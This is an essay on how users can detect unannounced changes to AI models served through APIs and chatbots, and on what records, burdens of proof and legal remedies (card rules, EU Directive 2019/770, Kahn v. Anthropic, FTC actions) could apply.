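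The first sample can also come from a published model instead of an earlier date. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine companies with Meta's released Llama weights, and 11 endpoints differed. Some differed from Meta's version as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed every test, but the paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

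### Inputs where two answers are nearly tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper test that also needs only text. It uses inputs for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. An API setting called temperature (T) controls how often the model picks a token other than the likeliest one. If two tokens lead the rest and their scores differ by d, the leader's probability is:

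1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens have tied scores, each has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a tester who used to get both answers now gets only one.

The researchers found such inputs by sending short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produced more than one answer. About three-quarters of 131 endpoints had at least one such input. A single input proves little, because an unchanged model with two equally likely answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five inputs, an unchanged model would do this on all five only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001).

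The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days, generally with five inputs each, and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which occurred on 29 January 2026 when the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model about twice the size.

The costs below are for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

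| Method | What the tester needs from the provider | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | An API that returns probabilities | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied inputs | The first word of each response | $2.20 |
| Comparing samples of answers | The text of the answers | $146 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | The text of the answers | $332 |

With other settings, comparing samples costs about $67 a year, which is still 30 times as much as using nearly tied inputs. A small developer could easily afford either of the cheaper methods.

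### What a detected change does not prove

None of these tests identifies the cause. A new model, a different system prompt and a new kind of processor can all shift the probabilities. In one of the 37 cases from 2025, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which probably meant a superficial change in the tokenizer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests meant to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, because honest providers also alter their output, for example through default system prompts or penalties on repeated words, and often don't document it.

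The result can also depend on the test. *AgentProv* (2026) reports three tests of the same nine endpoints. A test based on the model's choice of tools accepted seven as genuine, the test by Gao and colleagues accepted one, and the third accepted two. Some hosts had added hidden prompts, which may change a model's wording without changing its choice of tools. In a dispute, each side could pick the test that suited it, so any rule that relies on such evidence should specify the test in advance.

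A difference between versions also doesn't prove that quality fell. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on a coding test, the distance between their answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In one comparison, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish, so the measured distance was large even though neither was useful to a programmer. A user who wants to show that a product got worse has to score the answers as well as compare them.

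Chatbot subscribers have the least evidence of a change. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned probabilities, and consumer chat products don't show them. Testing a model through its API is a poor substitute for testing the chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the API and chatbot versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers could not confirm that both versions used the same snapshot. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests barely narrowed the gaps.

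Behavior in sensitive conversations can differ much more. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. An API test could therefore miss a change that matters to ChatGPT's users, or detect one that never reached them.

Providers can also defeat the tests. A provider that recognized the letter "x" as a monitoring request could keep answering it from the old model. It could also refuse very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason, but the change ruled out one-token checks through OpenRouter. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public test prompts and some secret ones that change over time. If only the answers to the secret prompts shift, the provider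 may have adapted to the public ones.

### Contracts that restrict testing

A provider's terms may bar users from running the tests, even if they can afford them. Abraham and Bucknall classed six providers' terms as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's ban it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between rivals and doesn't show that Anthropic would cut off a customer for checking whether a model had changed, but the customer can't be sure it wouldn't.

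Wang and colleagues tested chatbots by automating a web browser, and published their tool so that others could monitor chatbots continuously. But they warn that providers' terms may forbid such automation, even for research.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

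The protection is worth having, but the ban on commercial purposes would exclude many of the people who most need it, such as app developers who check a model to protect their business. A better condition would bar testers from using the results to build a competing model. The notice should also come after the test, since a provider warned in advance could prepare for it. A safe harbor would remove only the legal risk and would not oblige a provider to return probabilities or accept one-token requests.

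### Records that would settle the question

Providers could make most of this detective work unnecessary by keeping and sharing better records.

**A version identifier in every response** would let developers match a bad answer to a version. OpenAI included configuration codes in its responses, but in Ristea and Mavroudis's data, even the most common code for each model name appeared in only 7% to 19% of responses, so developers couldn't tell an important change from ordinary rotation among servers. OpenAI has since deprecated these codes and left them out of its newer API. A useful identifier would change when the provider changes the weights, system prompt, filters or another listed component, but not when a request goes to a different machine.

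A content hash, the kind of code Replicate uses to label its versions, is harder to get wrong because changing even one bit of a file produces a different code. A provider could publish a hash without revealing the weights, but the hash would reflect changes to the system prompt and filters only if the provider included them. The customer would also have to trust that the file with that hash produced the answer.

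Ristea and Mavroudis describe a way to reduce that trust. The model runs inside secure hardware, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration. This would be the strongest evidence available, but it needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that AI companies have not yet installed at the necessary scale. The method suits a model that a regulator has certified better than an ordinary chatbot.

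**A dated public log** is cheaper, also covers chatbots, and complements outside tests. The Together AI entry confirmed a change that a statistical test had detected and identified its cause. The study's seven other shifts had no such confirmation, and an entry without a test would not have provided the same evidence. Providers should correct mistakes by adding new entries and keeping the old ones, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the record during a dispute.

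**A right to a written answer** would help when the log contains nothing relevant. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A mortgage servicer could not lawfully treat a borrower's valid written request that way.

An AI user could make an equally simple request by naming the product, two dates and the difference they noticed. The provider would have to state whether it had changed any listed component between those dates and, if so, when. It would not have to reveal its system prompt or explain how a filter works. The provider could publish one answer for everyone who asked about the same product and period, which would keep costs down when thousands of people complain at once.

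For most products, the log and the written answer should come first, because they don't require new technology and can cover subscribers as well as developers. Identifiers and hashes are worth adding for API customers, whose software can store them.

### Who should have to prove what

The user should have to show that the product behaves differently, and the provider should then have to show what it did. Users could show a difference with saved answers to the same prompts from before and after the suspected change, or with an alert from an independent monitor. A user with only an impression of a change would be entitled to a written answer but nothing more. If the provider could not or would not produce records for the period, a court or regulator should presume that it made an unannounced change.

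Users shouldn't have to prove everything, mainly because the provider has the evidence. It can easily record a change to a system prompt, while an outsider has to infer the change from its effects and may never learn the cause. The provider also controls whether outside tests work, since it can withhold probabilities, block short requests and restrict benchmarking in its terms. If the user had to prove everything, the companies that kept the worst records would be the safest from complaints. Mortgage supervision already works in a similar way. CFPB examiners look for the servicer's evidence that it sent the transfer notices, so the check doesn't depend on borrowers proving that no letter came.

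Providers could object that chance alone will generate complaints. If 10,000 users each run a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on an unchanged model, about 100 will appear to find a change. The rule could require a second test on fresh answers, which would leave about one false alarm if the two results were independent.

A provider may also not know that its model has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic could have searched its records for a deliberate change to Claude and found none, because bugs had caused the change. A provider should be able to rebut the presumption with complete records, but it should have to correct its answer if it later finds a fault. It could also run the first-token test on its own products, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, and check complaints against the hourly readings.

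The presumption should cover only the change itself. That would be enough for remedies that don't depend on a loss, such as access to the old version. A user who wants compensation should still have to prove the loss and connect it to the change, because the user, unlike the provider, knows which report went wrong and what it cost.

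## Changes to prices, limits and usage terms, and the law that already applies

A servicing transfer does not change the loan's terms, so the mortgage rule offers little guidance when an AI provider raises a price, lowers a usage limit or claims new rights over users' data. Other laws already cover companies that change a contract's terms unilaterally. Some give customers more protection than the mortgage rule does, including a right to refuse the change.

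### Forty-five days' notice for a credit card

The US credit-card rule is the most detailed of these laws. Its central requirement is that a card issuer must send each affected customer written notice at least 45 days before a "significant change in account terms" takes effect. Congress created this requirement in the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which a Federal Reserve notice on govinfo summarizes. The rule itself is section 1026.9 of Regulation Z, in eCFR's *Subsequent disclosure requirements*.

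The regulation lists the changes that count as "significant". They include changes to the terms that the issuer had to disclose when the customer opened the account, such as interest rates and the main fees. An increase in the minimum payment and any new claim on the customer's property as security also count. As with the mortgage checklist, the issuer doesn't have to judge how much customers will mind. The notice must summarize the changes, usually in a table, and give the date they start. If the interest rate is going up, the issuer must also give up to four main reasons, in order of importance.

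Card issuers can't avoid the 45-day notice period with a contract clause that reserves the right to change terms. A customer who accepts such a clause hasn't agreed to any particular change. Continued use of the card doesn't count as agreement either, even where state law might treat it that way.

Customers can also reject some changes before they take effect. They then keep the old terms, and the issuer can't charge a fee or declare a default because they refused. But the issuer may stop them from using the card for new purchases, so the right mainly lets people pay off what they already owe on the terms they accepted. Customers more than 60 days behind don't have this right. It also doesn't cover increases in the minimum payment or the interest rate, though a rate increase is probably the change customers would most like to reject. For a rate increase, the issuer has to identify any balances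 that will keep the old rate.

An AI subscriber usually owes nothing after canceling, so a right to reject a change would add little for someone who pays monthly and can already cancel. That right would matter more to someone who has paid for a year. A provider that wanted to change the terms after four months could wait until renewal to apply the new terms to that subscriber, or offer a refund for the remaining eight months.

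#### Cutting a limit

Under the card rule, an issuer can lower a customer's credit limit without 45 days' warning. But it can't charge an over-limit fee or a penalty rate just because the customer exceeded the new limit until 45 days after telling them about it.

The credit-limit rule is a useful model for AI allowances because some providers sell extra usage to subscribers who run out. Suppose a provider suddenly cuts a plan's monthly allowance from 100 hours to 60, and extra hours cost $2 each. A subscriber who normally uses 90 hours would have to buy 30 more, adding $60 to that month's bill. Under a similar rule, the provider could still stop everyone at 60 hours to cope with heavy demand, but it couldn't charge for the hours it had removed until 45 days after giving notice. Like the 60-day payment protection, this would keep a company from collecting money that customers owe only because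 they didn't know about its change.

Under a separate rule in the same regulation, a lender can restrict a home equity credit line under certain conditions without advance notice, but must write to the customer within three business days afterward and give specific reasons. An AI provider that has to tighten limits during an overload could do the same.

Some changes don't need a notice. Card issuers don't have to give customers advance notice of lower charges, an introductory rate that ends on terms disclosed at the start, or a variable rate that follows a public index. An AI rule could likewise exempt lower prices, higher limits and the end of a clearly advertised trial.

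### A revised contract posted on a website

Outside industries with special rules, a company's power to change its terms depends mostly on contract law. In July 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Douglas v. Talk America*, a case that began with something close to a servicing transfer. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, which then sold that business to Talk America. The new company posted on its website a revised contract that added charges and sent disputes to arbitration.

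Douglas sued, and a lower court ordered him to arbitrate, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the order. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* that the court noted Douglas had not gone back to the website, and would have had no reason to look for a new contract if he had. Customers have no duty to keep checking whether the provider has changed the terms. According to Stanford CIS (2007), no federal appeals court had previously considered whether a customer was bound by a new contract when the only notice was its posting on the provider's website.

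The decision has two limits that matter for AI products. FindLaw's *The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Rightly Holds That* (2007) pointed out that the court did not explain what notice would have been enough. The judges also never saw Douglas's original contract. The law firm Fenwick (2007) suggested that the result might have been different if customers had agreed in that contract to notice by website. Many online contracts now include some kind of change clause, so a company in Talk America's position would have an argument that the court did not have to address.

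Even a broad reading of *Douglas* protects only the old contract terms. A subscriber can argue that an arbitration clause added without notice doesn't apply, but to challenge a model replacement made without notice, the subscriber first has to find a term guaranteeing the old model.

### What the providers' own terms reserve

AI providers' consumer terms differ in how much warning they promise. These were the main clauses in the versions in force during 2025:

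| Provider | Changes to the terms | Changes to the service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, if a change materially hurts users | At least 30 days' notice of a subscription price increase, which starts at the next renewal |
| Google | Reasonable advance notice of material changes, except for new features and urgent situations | Reasonable advance notice of material changes that hurt users, except in urgent situations |
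| Anthropic | Revision at Anthropic's discretion, with continued use after posting or notice counting as agreement | A right to add or remove features and to raise or lower capacity limits |

All three expected users who disagreed with new terms to stop using the service. Providers can revise these clauses too, so anyone in a dispute needs the version that applied on the date of the change.

OpenAI's fixed 30 days' notice was the clearest promise about the terms, and a court could easily decide whether the company had kept it. But the promise did not cover changes to the model, because a provider can lower reasoning effort or edit a system prompt without changing the terms. Google's clause on changes to the service came closer to covering them, since a worse model might count as a material change that hurts users. However, Google would have been the first to decide whether it did, and "reasonable"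 notice has no fixed length.

Anthropic's sales pages have a similar reservation next to the prices. Karl Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit described below, quotes the small print: "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." A card issuer could not use such a sentence as a customer's agreement to a particular change. An AI provider can at least argue that the customer agreed, because no equivalent of the card rule applies to AI providers.

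### The Federal Trade Commission on quiet changes

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever a company's contract allows. In 2004 the FTC charged that Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' information with other companies, without notifying the customers or getting their consent. According to the FTC, the change applied even to information customers had provided under the earlier policy. Gateway settled the case.

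The FTC returned to the subject in a February post on its technology blog, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). It was concerned that AI developers would rewrite their privacy promises to get training data from their own customers. Its main warning, quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), was that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices and tells consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

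VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the FTC's language strong but late, and cited a change Google made in July 2023 as an example. The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reposted the FTC's text a year later and described it as a position paper, which overstates its weight. A blog post is not a regulation, and new leaders at the agency can take a different view without any formal procedure. The Gateway settlement bound only Gateway. Section 5 itself is the lasting part, but the FTC would have to show in each case that a company had broken it.

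Both the settlement and the post concern data. To apply the same reasoning to a silent update, the FTC would need a promise that the update broke. That would be easy to find if a provider advertised a particular model and secretly served a cheaper one, but hard if it sold "access to our best models" and lowered their default effort, because it could argue that subscribers still had what it advertised. The FTC could also call the secrecy unfair without relying on a promise, but it would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. That would be difficult if each person lost only a dollar or two, although small losses to very many people can count as substantial.

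### Article 19 of the EU directive on digital services

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers changes to a product as well as to its terms. Article 19 applies to digital content and services that a business supplies to consumers over a period of time.

*Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) distinguishes changes that bring a service up to the standard the contract requires, updates that keep it there, and changes the business makes by choice. Repairing a fault like the ones in Claude in 2025 would normally belong to the first two groups. Replacing a working model with another usually belongs to the third, and the business may do that only if:

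- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra for it
- the business informs the consumer clearly

If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access to the service or use of it, the business must also explain the change reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The directive's rules on ending a contract also entitle the consumer to a refund for any remaining period already paid for.

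The 30 days run from the change or from the day the consumer receives the information, whichever is later. If a provider replaces a model on 1 March 2027 and tells a subscriber on 20 April, the subscriber can leave until 20 May. The mortgage protection would have nine days left on 20 April. If the provider never tells the subscriber, the 30 days have arguably not begun.

The right to leave doesn't apply if the business lets the consumer keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract's standard. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, subscribers who could switch back to high effort arguably had this option, but Pro subscribers using the desktop program did not. Offering an old model only on a more expensive plan wouldn't qualify.

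The article doesn't define "minor," and a subscriber whose legal summaries got worse while everyone else's improved might have trouble persuading a provider that the harm was real. The article protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover app developers. It gives consumers a right to leave but not a right to damages. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* lists compensation among the matters that the directive leaves to national law. But the European Union fully harmonized the rules on modification, so a member state generally can't add stricter ones, much as US states can't require a longer mortgage notice.

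### Lawsuits over reduced limits

The most informative US case so far is *Kahn v. Anthropic*, which concerns the Max subscriptions to Claude. Anthropic advertised them as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. In late July 2025 it emailed subscribers to announce weekly limits, and estimated how many hours of work with its Sonnet 4 model most people on each plan could expect. Kahn's complaint puts the three emails side by side:

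| Plan | Monthly price | Expected hours per week | Multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 |

According to the complaint, each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so nobody could make this comparison from one message. An accurate, timely notice can still omit the figure that would show customers what they are getting.

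Anthropic answered that the multiples applied to each five-hour session, not to the week. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception". Kahn alleged that one fully used session could consume 15% of the weekly allowance, so about seven such sessions would use it up.

On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let part of the case continue, including claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation. Tse reasoned that people who pay by the month could plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage per month (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*). *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the explanation about sessions was two links away from the main sales pages. Tse had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as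 true at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone.

The claim most like a complaint about a silent change did worse. According to Constantin, Tse rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods, although the plaintiffs may amend the claims they lost. So far, the advertised number has helped subscribers more than the complaint about changed limits. Providers rarely advertise a number for the quality of a model's answers, so users who complain about quality would have less to rely on.

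Kahn also lost a claim under a California consumer law, at least for now, because he had not shown that his use was personal rather than commercial. The other plaintiff, Solomon Smith, kept the same claim. Many people pay for an AI subscription themselves and use it for both work and private projects, and a law limited to personal use would exclude some of them.

In a second proposed class action, the users' situation more closely resembles that of a borrower who gets no transfer notice. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* describes two users who accuse the AI search company Perplexity of sharply reducing its services without notice, midway through fixed-term subscriptions. If they can prove this, their position is stronger than a monthly subscriber's, because they had already paid for the months in which they say they got less.

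### The FTC's inquiries and new European rules

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Nothing in that description shows that the FTC is looking into silent updates, and a subpoena does not accuse either company of a violation.

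The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative website design, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and other problems with online contracts. Its 2026 work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The act would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so it gives subscribers no rights yet.

New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. An AI rule could apply a similar presumption to providers without records.

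But the rules cover only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. They could help someone made ill by a change in a chatbot's behavior, but not a subscriber who got worse answers for a month or a firm that lost a client.

### What a $20 subscriber could recover

Suppose a provider quietly lowers reasoning effort for 12 days of a 30-day month. A subscriber who pays $20 a month has paid $8 for those days. If the product was a quarter less useful, the loss is:

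$20 × 12/30 × 1/4 = $2

To recover $2 under an actual-damages rule, the subscriber would have to prove that the change happened, that it made the product a quarter less useful, and that notice would have prevented the loss. A $30 filing fee alone would be 15 times the amount at stake. *Murray v. Newrez* shows that such a claim can fail when the plaintiff can't connect a missing notice to a particular loss.

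With a million subscribers, the total loss is $2 million. If 1,000 of them sued and won, the provider would pay $2,000 in damages, which is trivial if the change saved it $500,000 in computing. A class action could combine the claims, and Kahn's complaint argues for one partly because few subscribers could afford to sue alone. But the losses differ, since someone who was on vacation lost nothing and someone who used the tool all day may have lost much more than $2.

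An AI rule could combine actual damages with other remedies:

| Remedy | What the subscriber has to prove | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | The change, the loss and the link between them | $2 |
| Refund for the affected days | The dates, which the provider should already have | $8 |
| Fixed sum of $25 | That the provider gave no notice | $25 |
| Regulator's fine | Nothing | None, unless the regulator also orders refunds |

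**Refunds** work best for small losses. The provider knows who subscribed and for how long, so it can credit every account without waiting for claims. A full $8 refund overpays most people, but it avoids an argument over whether the product was 10% or 40% worse. The refund should cover only the days between the deadline for the notice and the notice itself. With a million subscribers, each day of delay would cost the provider about $667,000, which gives it a strong reason to publish the log entry on time. A provider could still hide the change and hope nobody noticed, so concealment has to cost more than the refund.

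Fixed sums make it worthwhile for one person to complain, but the total can far exceed the harm. At $25 each, a million subscribers would receive $25 million for a $2 million loss, even if the cause was a clerical mistake in the log. A $1 million cap like the one in the mortgage statute would leave them $1 each, which is too little. It would be better to limit who gets paid, so that the provider owes $25 only to subscribers who asked in writing whether the product had changed and got a false answer or none by the deadline. An honest provider could then avoid paying by checking its records and replying on time.

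Fines can address a pattern that no subscriber has reason to pursue, but only if a regulator is able and willing to impose them. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order or violates a specific rule, which is one reason to write the notice duty into a rule instead of relying on section 5's general ban. State attorneys general could also enforce the duty, so protection wouldn't depend on one agency's priorities.

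Actual damages would still be necessary for large losses, because an $8 credit does little for a freelancer whose client rejects a $3,000 report. The freelancer should have to show the loss, its cause, and that ordinary checking would not have caught the error. People who use the product for work should be able to bring this claim, since they are the most likely to lose that much.

Giving companies a short period to fix the problem would keep some of these disputes out of court. Under the California consumer law in Kahn's case, a customer who wants damages must first send the company a written demand and give it 30 days to correct the problem. An AI subscriber could use that letter to ask for the refund, access to the old version and the dates of the change.
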